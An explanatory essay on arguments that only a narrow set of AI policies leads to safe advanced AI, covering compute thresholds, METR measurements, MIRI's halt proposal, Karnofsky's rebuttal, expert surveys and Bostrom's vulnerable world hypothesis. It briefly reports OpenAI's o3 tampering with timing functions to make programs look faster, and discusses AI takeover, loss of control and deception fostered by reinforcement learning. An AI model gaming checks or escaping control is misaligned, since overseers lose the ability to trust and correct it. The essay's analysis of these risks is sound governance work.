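# Narrow policy windows for reaching safe advanced AI

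## What it means to say that the path to safe AI is narrow

Some writers on artificial intelligence believe that only a small share of the policies open to governments would lead to safe advanced AI, and that most of those policies will soon be out of reach. They speak of a narrow path or a closing window, though they do not all mean the same thing. The idea appears in a technology executive's book, a campaign group's plan, a TED talk and several policy papers. The accompanying proposals range from tracking computer chips to an international ban on building the most powerful systems.

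### The technology in question

Today's leading AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights as it goes. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. So much policy thinking concentrates on training because far fewer sites could train such a model than could run a copy of it.

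Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that number, above which governments ban, license or monitor training. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability, makes these thresholds less effective over time. A threshold that stops a dangerous model this year may not stop an equally capable one later, because the later model can be trained with less compute. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010 and that better algorithms add a gain of about three times a year. Multiplied together, these give combined growth of 12 to 15 times a year.

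Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors define AGI differently, and some forecasters use their own milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two. The first, "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually every task, which is close to superintelligence.

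A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. CFG recounts a small case from 2025, when the testing nonprofit METR caught OpenAI's o3 model tampering with timing functions so that its programs seemed to run faster than they did. The fear about superintelligence is that it could have the same kind of fault and people could no longer correct it.

METR measures AI capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with tasks that would take humans far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's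 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Before that update, METR's plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, or rising eightfold each year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled around every seven months (METR, 2026), or a little over threefold each year. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

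Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. How well the horizons apply to everyday work is more disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra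 at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. So a long time horizon mostly describes well-specified work with a checkable answer, and doesn't mean that a model can take over an office job for the same number of hours.

Much of AI research is also software work, so AI systems could do the research that builds more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes it as a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces a more capable model. Whether the loop speeds up by itself, with compute held fixed, depends on every link. For example, more labour might not add much to the total research effort if experiments need chips that labour can't replace.

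There is now some evidence of how much AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasters have nevertheless shortened their timelines. At their most bullish, Lifland and colleagues had given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, but all of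 them now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Davidson also now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderately changed the odds of runaway progress to superintelligence after that.

### Breadth, timing and position

"Narrow" can describe how many policies work, how long they stay available, or where they lie.

The path is narrow in breadth if only a small share of the policies that governments could adopt towards advanced AI would lead to a safe outcome. This is the strict form of the narrow-path claim. The share depends on how one counts, since anybody can split one policy into fifty variants, so it is best to count broadly different kinds of policy that governments might really choose. A small share does not necessarily mean a small chance of success, because governments could know which policies work, just as the owner of a combination lock knows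 which combination opens it.

Timing matters because policy windows can close. A policy window is a period in which a measure is both technically workable and politically possible, and it closes when either condition ends. For example, chips might spread too widely for anyone to trace, or AI companies might grow too influential for a legislature to restrain. Foreclosure is the loss of an option in this way, either outright or because it has become far more difficult or expensive. The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can recover the option.

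Position concerns the dangers on either side of the path. Suppose policies lie on a line from no control to total control, and call the amount of control *c*. The claim about position is that the outcome is safe only when *c* is between two limits, so that *a* < *c* < *b*. One kind of disaster happens below *a* and another above *b*. Breadth is the gap *b* − *a* compared with the whole line, and timing is how soon the gap closes. Real policies differ in more ways than the amount of control, but the line is enough to show that claims about position, breadth and timing are separate.

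Each of these senses of "narrow" can hold without the others. If only a worldwide halt to training above some compute threshold would work, the path is narrow in breadth. But if chip factories also stay few enough to keep such a halt feasible for fifty years, there is no need to hurry, and if extra control never does any harm, there is no risk of going too far.

Some people think there is little time to act but still a wide range of possible outcomes. For example, researchers writing for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describe the range of possible AI futures as "extraordinarily wide" and the window for shaping them as rapidly narrowing. Both can be true because many options can disappear together if they depend on the same thing. Barnett argues that a government would need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it, namely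 the ability to monitor what AI chips are doing. A government that lost track of the chips could therefore lose many policy options at once.

As for position, a motorway has a ditch on either side and is still wide. It may also stay open indefinitely.

Three sample statements show what the distinctions are good for.

"Only a treaty can work" is a claim about the path's breadth. It means that national laws and company pledges would not be enough on their own, but it does not imply a deadline or a danger from excessive control. It also does not imply that every treaty would be enough. Treaties differ, above all in verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. If only treaties with intrusive inspections would work, the path is narrower than the slogan suggests.

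"We have until 2030" is a claim about timing, and it could be true whether one policy would work or a hundred. It also leaves unclear what has to happen by then. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, by CFG's count. If a similar law had to be in force at the start of 2030, legislators would need to start before the end of 2026, but they would have much longer if 2030 were only the deadline for starting.

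The claim that too little control and too much are both fatal places safe policies between two extremes. Someone could accept it and still think that most policies under discussion fall comfortably in between. It does conflict with the belief that more caution is always safer, which a person who insists on a treaty might well hold.

### How the phrase spread

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the phrase to describe a position between two bad outcomes in *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book on AI and synthetic biology written with Michael Bhaskar. Penguin, its publisher, describes the book's question as whether we can forge a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia. Suleyman set no date by which humanity would be safely across. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him as saying that the path "must be walked forever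 from here on out". Timing still matters, because the chances of muddling through shrink as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more pervasive, according to a passage from the book reproduced on the website Principus. Suleyman was not confident that the path exists at all. The excerpt in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024) includes the judgement that containing the new technologies does not appear possible from where we stand today.

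In 2024 the campaign organisation ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. "Narrow" here mostly describes how few approaches would be adequate. *A Narrow Path* sets out conditions that an adequate response to the risk of extinction must satisfy, and reports finding no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem.

In an April 2025 TED talk, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology revived the idea of the narrow path as a position between two dangers. He said that AI spread freely leads to chaos and AI locked away in a few hands leads to dystopia. In the published text of the talk, *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) urged countries to coordinate on finding another course "even if we don't know what it is yet", so a claim about position evidently doesn't require a particular policy. The same page recommends ControlAI's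 material as further reading, so readers encounter both senses of the phrase together.

### The argument in five premises

Most of these accounts rest on the same general argument, outlined below. Few authors state it in full, and they rely on its parts to different degrees.

1. The default course, on which companies and states go on building more capable AI much as they do now, is likely to end in catastrophe.
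2. Most alternatives to the default course fail too.
3. The alternatives that would work are disappearing.
4. Their loss is hard to reverse.
5. Governments should therefore act before the evidence is complete.

Premise 2 is the claim about breadth, and premise 3 is the claim about timing. No premise states the claim about position, but it is one possible reason for premise 2, because if disaster lies on both sides, a policy can fail by doing too much or too little.

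Premise 4 adds to premise 3 that some losses are much harder to reverse than others. Political options can return, since a state that turns inspectors away this year may admit them next year. But nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method once it has spread. Barnett therefore classes the refusal of international verification as reversible and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If every loss were reversible, a government could wait for a warning event (a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe that shifts opinion towards action) and take up its options then.

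The last premise is the conclusion, and it follows from the other four only with the added judgement that acting too early is less bad than acting too late. Barnett tries to make that judgement easy by recommending measures that cost relatively little today, such as tracking chips, and that keep stricter ones possible. Their appeal is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance where the points of no return lie, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late.

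Authors also differ in how much they rely on premise 1. Lifland and colleagues rely on it a good deal. They write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Barnett relies on it less, assuming only that governments may one day conclude they need restraint, meaning any government limit on AI development, from slowing it to halting it. A reader who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely can reject premise 1 as stated and still agree with Barnett that governments should keep the option of restraint.

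## The argument that almost every policy path fails

The fullest case for premises 1 and 2, that the default course is likely to end in catastrophe and that most alternatives fail too, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of its Technical Governance Team, sorted the ways the world might respond to advanced AI into four scenarios. It rejected three as too dangerous and kept the fourth, a global halt to the most advanced AI development. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher called the halt the most credible path to avoiding extinction. By April 2026 the position had hardened, and MIRI's *Summary* of the paper called a global halt the "only sufficient response".

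Barnett and Scher rate each scenario against four dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals disempower humanity and probably drive it extinct. The others are catastrophic misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a bad order such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
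|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are judgements, which follow mainly from the general description of each scenario, so the reasoning behind them matters more than the ratings.

### A global halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to start with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Using it would begin a halt. Governments would first contain any system that already posed an acute danger. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that might last decades, during which narrow AI could still help with problems in biology and medicine. Governments would lift the moratorium once they had justified confidence that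 further development would not cause catastrophe. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement for a halt.

The scenario assumes that enough states would agree to a halt and could enforce it for as long as the safety research takes. Barnett and Scher concede that readers may dispute both assumptions and that a halt is not politically tractable at present. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as precedents, but rely little on them. Earlier bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to both armies and businesses before the point where development has to stop. Enforcement would also depend heavily on control of AI chips, which gets harder as algorithms improve or as more countries learn to make the chips. Whoever controls the world's computing power could also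 abuse it, which is presumably why the halt scores no better than "mid" on lock-in.

A halt that held would remove the source of loss-of-control risk, since nobody would be building the systems in question. But the table's first row describes a halt that already exists and works, while the row for the national project includes what could go wrong on the way to the project's goal. Governments today can only try for a halt, and the attempt might produce an agreement that some states secretly break, one that collapses after a change of government, or no agreement at all. A fair comparison would include those risks. The halt might still be the better option, partly because the off switch would help against terrorism and other misuse even if nobody ever used it for a full halt.

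### A US national project

In this scenario, the US government takes over or directs domestic AI development, keeps chips and secrets from rivals, and uses AI to automate AI research, hoping to reach superintelligence first. If it succeeded, the US would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no other actor could effectively challenge it, and would use it to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Barnett and Scher base the scenario on writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

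They list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise:

1. The US lead turns out to be too small.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. Rivals turn to sabotage or war rather than let the US dominate them.
4. Progress stalls because chips run short or automated research yields too little.
5. The AI is misaligned.
6. Superintelligence doesn't deliver a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still holds.
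7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government balks at the steps needed to secure the world.

The list mixes catastrophes with failures that would only keep the project from reaching its goal. If automated research stalls, for instance, there is no superintelligence to lose control of. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven failures had an independent 20 per cent chance of happening. The project would then reach its goal about 21 per cent of the time. But only four of the seven are plainly catastrophic (the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, misalignment and a seizure of power), and the project would avoid all four about 41 per cent of the time. Both numbers are too low when extinction is at stake, but the second is the relevant one because premise 2 is about whether the world comes through safely.

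The argument rests mainly on the risk of misalignment. A project in a race has little time to notice and solve safety problems, and a lead of a year or two won't help if the solutions need decades of research. This reasoning is sound if alignment is hard. But Barnett and Scher write that nobody knows exactly how hard it is, and they mostly refer readers to earlier papers for the claim that loss of control is the default. A reader who expects alignment to be fairly easy would think the national project much less likely to lead to loss of control, though the dangers of war and a seizure of power would remain.

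### Light regulation

In this scenario, governments leave the important decisions to AI companies but may help them with security. Barnett and Scher think this is close to the present situation, and MIRI still described the world that way in April 2026.

They first object that it can't last, because governments will step in once private companies' models affect national security. Events so far have matched this prediction. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But even if the policy can't last, a better one could replace it.

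The second complaint is that, in the meantime, companies race each other, foreign states steal their models, and developers release highly capable models for anyone to use. One proposed answer is defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in protective technologies so that dangerous AI in the wrong hands does limited harm. Barnett and Scher doubt that it could work in every domain that matters. Biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a suicidal terrorist. This is a serious objection to relying on defence alone, but a weaker one to a policy that also controls the supply of dangerous materials. Barnett and Scher accept that such controls would improve the odds, though they expect them to need much more government involvement.

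They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has satisfactorily explained how the current trajectory could continue without a major risk of extinction. The lack of a plan is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that no plan could work. Their own preferred scenario also lacks a complete plan, because they list the detailed design of the off switch among about 400 open research questions.

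### Mutual threats of sabotage

States might also hold AI back by threatening to wreck one another's most advanced projects, the deterrence strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. A state would have to detect a dangerous project and disable it within the rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to reach dangerous capabilities once it stops holding back:

detection time + sabotage time < breakout time

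As long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, detection and sabotage are both probably feasible. The condition could fail if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous, or if AI systems that can do AI research made breakout time very short. Security is also difficult, because projects would have to keep terrorists out yet stay open enough for rival states to see inside. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side learns to block the methods already used.

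Barnett and Scher are much less confident here, and admit considerable uncertainty about whether such a regime is likely or stable. Their suggestions for stabilising it, such as agreed monitoring and dismantling data centres, would turn it into something like an off switch. They still call the strategy reckless, but their analysis supports a milder verdict, that it is unproven and could lead to war. Their best point is that deterrence addresses only the fear of a rival's advantage. Even if the US and China could convincingly promise not to seek dominance, they might still rush to build misaligned superintelligence for economic reasons.

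### Paths that mix or switch

An argument by elimination works only if the list of options is complete, and Barnett and Scher don't claim that theirs is. They describe the four scenarios as illustrative and expect events to combine them. No scenario is devoted to strict national licensing of frontier models without a halt. They discuss a joint international project to build advanced AI slowly mainly as something to consider once a halt is in place. Reducing the options to "halt" and "no halt" would make the list complete, but then three bad examples would not show that every path without a halt is bad.

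Barnett and Scher reject the alternatives mostly on two general assumptions, that alignment is hard and that defence will not keep pace with offence everywhere. They consider three ways in which light regulation might end well. One actor could use advanced AI to take control of all AI development, democracies could build defences good enough to make other projects harmless, or states could sign an agreement and check each other's compliance. They accept that a government could pursue all three at once, but object that the combination would still need alignment to be relatively easy and defensive technology to hold against rogue actors. They add that an agreement banning misaligned AI but allowing progress would be impossible for now, because current methods cannot reliably tell a misaligned system from an aligned one.

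The same objection would apply to many of the scenarios left off the list, so these omissions weaken the argument less than one might expect. Any doubt about the two assumptions is more serious, because it weakens the case against several scenarios at once.

A path that starts in another scenario can still end in a halt, and Barnett and Scher's diagram includes such routes. A national project could turn into a halt, and having already merged the country's AI companies might make that easier. Export controls and better security for model weights would help with either policy. So the claim that almost every path fails is about where paths end, and it leaves much open about how they start.

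However, switching late would require the project's leaders to recognise that their strategy was too dangerous while they were still racing, and they might have to give up power they had just gained. MIRI also thinks authoritarian lock-in is more likely if one dominant country imposes the halt than if many countries negotiate it beforehand.

### How steps and routes combine

Much of the disagreement is about whether success requires everything to go right or only one thing. All the numbers below are illustrative.

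Suppose a plan has five required steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The whole plan has a 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, or about 17 per cent, chance of working. If there are three such plans, independent of each other, and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.168)³ ≈ 0.42, or 42 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about every step and still disagree about the outcome, because one sees only a single plan and the other sees several.

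The plans would be independent only if they had nothing in common. If all three depend on one shared step, such as alignment being tractable, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 42 to 39 per cent. With three shared steps it is 30 per cent. With all five shared, the plans are identical and the chance is 17 per cent, the same as for a single plan.

A shared step also caps the chance that at least one route succeeds. If the alignment step has a 10 per cent chance instead of 70, and the other steps stay the same, three routes that share it have a combined chance of about 6 per cent, and adding more routes could never raise that above 10. This is close to Barnett and Scher's position on strategies that continue developing advanced AI. It explains why they give little weight to the number of such strategies, and why a more optimistic view of alignment would change so much.

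Correlation can also work in a plan's favour. A government competent enough to manage the first step will probably be better than average at the second. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance and each later one rises to 85 per cent after the success before it, the whole plan has about a 37 per cent chance of working. Dividing a plan into many steps without raising the odds after each success can easily make it look hopeless. Estimates for a halt need the same care, because a halt also needs several things to go right: political agreement, enforcement, enough staying power to last until the research is done, and a safe way to end it.

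### Success through many partial measures

The main objection to premise 2 is that safety may not require any plan to work from start to finish. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later joined Anthropic, argued this in *Success without dignity* (2023). He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent even if the community working on existential risk from AI hardly grows in size or influence and makes no surprising discoveries. He compared society's likely defences to a bed net with gaping holes, which might still protect the person under it from malaria.

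His story has two stages. First, developers align AI systems of roughly human ability, perhaps because this turns out to be easy or because fairly basic measures are enough. For example, they might train some AIs to find faults in others, or test models intensively for bad behaviour. Second, aligned systems come to greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help with the remaining problems. They might find a cheap alignment method that works for more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose standards and monitoring. They might also fix security holes so well that people could contain even extremely capable AI.

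Part of the 2023 argument is out of date. Karnofsky was reassured that the best models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards results and so may reward deception. He expected this to get worse, and it has, because developers now rely far more on reinforcement learning. But the general argument doesn't depend on that detail, and he has kept to it. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, one chapter is titled "The world is handling AGI about as badly as possible". Even so, by Wiblin's summary, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of things going well if people remain reckless, while insisting that they were taking far more risk than they should.

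*Success without dignity* also answers three reasons for thinking the situation hopeless: AI might quickly pass human level before anyone has aligned human-level systems to help, human-level ability might bring ambitious misaligned goals with it, and a few misaligned AIs might be able to cause catastrophe even against many aligned ones. Karnofsky thought each less than 50 per cent likely. But if any one of them would be fatal, and they were independent, the chance that at least one held would be 78 per cent at 40 per cent each, or 49 per cent at 20 per cent each. A sceptic who doubts an argument because it needs many claims to be true therefore has to check whether the opposing argument does too.

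Those who want a halt usually reply that one uncontrolled superintelligence would undo every partial success. Survivors of accidents with ordinary technology can learn from them and repair the damage, but humanity could not recover from a system that permanently disempowered it. If each new frontier system had a 1 per cent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that none of the first hundred escaped would be about 37 per cent. More safeguards would reduce the risk from each system, but perhaps by less than if they failed independently, because a system clever enough to defeat one may well be able to defeat the rest.

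Karnofsky conceded that misaligned AIs might cause an existential catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered, but he thought optimism was the right default once most powerful AIs were aligned. He noted that capable people occasionally want mass destruction, and so far none have achieved it. Aligned AIs throughout the economy would also make it harder for a misaligned one to gather resources unnoticed. So the reply is decisive only if a single system can get so far ahead that nothing else can oppose it. That depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, and on whether the aligned systems improve with it.

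One reader of *Success without dignity* objected to the word "luck". The reader argued that the inventors of social media and processed food showed little foresight about the long-term effects, and that humanity has never really controlled technological progress. A good outcome would therefore require a large change for the better, not just the absence of a disaster. This is a fair worry about the quality of the future, but a weaker argument for premise 2, since societies have survived those technologies despite managing them badly.

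### What experts expect

Premise 1 is that catastrophe is likely on the default course. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. Experts still give estimates, but these depend on who is asked and what counts as a catastrophe.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology,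 surveyed national security professionals.

| Survey | Outcome in question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median expert: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 | Mean: 21.5% with no new safeguards |
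| Institute for Security and Technology | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance |

The high figure from Saeri and colleagues is based on a much lower threshold of harm. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute used a similarly low threshold, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, its median expert gave a probability of 62 per cent.

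Who was surveyed matters as much as the definition. The national security professionals included former US under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, and a third of them expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

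The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI worked through the question together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

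Forecasters may also have misjudged the pace. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the institute's expert panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. But the vast majority of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than those of AI company leaders, who warn that superintelligence is imminent. The 10 per cent figure for rapid progress applies if those leaders are right, and the 2 per cent figure applies if progress is slow.

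Even 10 per cent is far from "likely". But the forecasters were estimating what will happen, including how governments will respond, while premise 1 concerns what would happen if nobody changed course. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. Suppose a forecaster thinks the default course has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the world has a 20 per cent chance of staying on it, and every other course is safe. That forecaster's overall estimate would be 10 per cent. A threshold of mass death also leaves out futures in which AI takes control and most people live. The surveys therefore don't refute premise 1, but they give it little support. Barnett and Scher base it mainly on the technical argument that nobody knows how to align superintelligence.

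The level of risk also matters for premise 2, because it affects what counts as failure. A package of partial measures that halves a 90 per cent risk leaves 45 per cent, which hardly anyone would call a path to safety. The same package would cut a 10 per cent risk to 5 per cent, which is still alarming but might compare well with the risks of attempting a halt.

Saeri and colleagues' panel judged that, with no new safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, by its low threshold for catastrophe. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five, though the chance stayed above 5 per cent for all 24. The mitigations would be a large improvement over no new safeguards, but they would still fail by a standard that requires the risk to be close to zero.

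## Avoiding both loss of control and concentrated power

An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI development everywhere might also be strong enough to become a tyranny. Control over AI development can range from none to total. Below a lower limit *a*, somebody could build or release an AI system that causes a catastrophe. Above an upper limit *b*, whoever does the controlling could become a tyrant. If *a* is higher than *b*, no amount of control is safe.

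### Openness and overreach

In an excerpt from *The Coming Wave* published by Porchlight Books, Suleyman writes that almost every basic technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread widely. He argues that if AI and synthetic biology do the same, people who want to do harm will gain enormous power. The alternative is containment, which Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies at any stage. But containing something that spreads so easily could require watching a great many people, and Suleyman writes that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia" (quoted in Business Monthly). He also thinks that giving up the technology would leave humanity "exposed and precarious" without its benefits.

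In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that if developers kept releasing every new generation of models for anyone to download, small groups or even individuals could end up with "state-like powers". He meant future models, perhaps a hundred to ten thousand times larger than those of 2023, and he thought Meta's release of Llama 2 had done no material harm. Restricting release is itself a way of concentrating power, and Suleyman admitted to a conflict of interest because he ran an AI company that stood to gain from limits on free competitors.

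*AI's Wave*, a review by Mitcham and Fuchs, goes through the ten steps towards containment that end Suleyman's book. Suleyman wants a safety research programme on the scale of Apollo, audits to check that safety measures work, and export controls or similar choke points to gain time. He wants critics to build technology themselves, companies to combine profit with a social purpose, and governments to develop technology, set standards for it, and sign something like a nuclear treaty. The remaining steps are a culture of caution among developers, popular movements, and enough coherence for all these measures to reinforce each other. Most of the steps strengthen control over technology. Audits and public pressure could also restrain the people who exercise that control, but much more of the list is about avoiding catastrophe than about avoiding dystopia.

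Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the steps naive. They argue that an international AI safety programme would be more like ending poverty than landing on the moon, which was a daunting but well-defined problem. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book in *Joint Force Quarterly*, object that Suleyman relies too much on the nation-state, since no single state could contain technologies that almost anyone can use. They would have states give up some sovereignty, with a world government as the most extreme option. If they are right, control has to be worldwide as well as strict, which makes concentrated power more dangerous because nobody could move to a country beyond its reach.

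Harris focuses on who holds the power of AI, whereas Suleyman focuses on how tightly it is controlled. Harris's TED talk describes two directions. "Let It Rip" gives every business, scientist and teenager the latest models. This probably leads to chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud and hacking, and help for people doing dangerous things with biology. "Lock It Down" keeps the technology with a few trusted companies or a state. This probably leads to dystopia, with extreme concentrations of wealth and power and surveillance of whole populations. Harris adds that both scenarios assume people can control AI at all. A secretive laboratory could lose control of a system just as an open one could, so this third danger applies to both directions.

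Tristan Harris's first steps are modest. He suggests product liability rules and limits on manipulative AI companions for children to guard against chaos, and campaigns against pervasive surveillance and protection for whistleblowers to guard against dystopia. Liability won't deter a terrorist, but some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, address one danger without increasing the other. Harris still listed misuse, concentrated power and ubiquitous surveillance together as things to avoid in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026).

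### When ordinary government is not enough

The most careful argument that *a* might be very high is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't drawn a black one so far, but Bostrom thinks this was luck. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If they had needed only glass, metal and a battery, and one person in a million were willing to use one, today's world would have about 8,000 potential bombers.

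The next premise concerns the present way of governing the world, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that many people will act selfishly, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

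The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The hypothesis sets no date, so even if it is true, we can infer little from it about this century. Bostrom regards it as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

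Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike with no risk of retaliation | Global governance |
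| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by everyone with access |

He also considers stopping technology and changing people's motives. He counts stopping all technological development as an existential catastrophe in itself, though slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could help. Changing motives does little against Type 1. Suppose nobody knows how many willing destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the uncertainty is spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people lowers it by log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the chance of devastation falls by only 0.3/5, or 6 percentage points.

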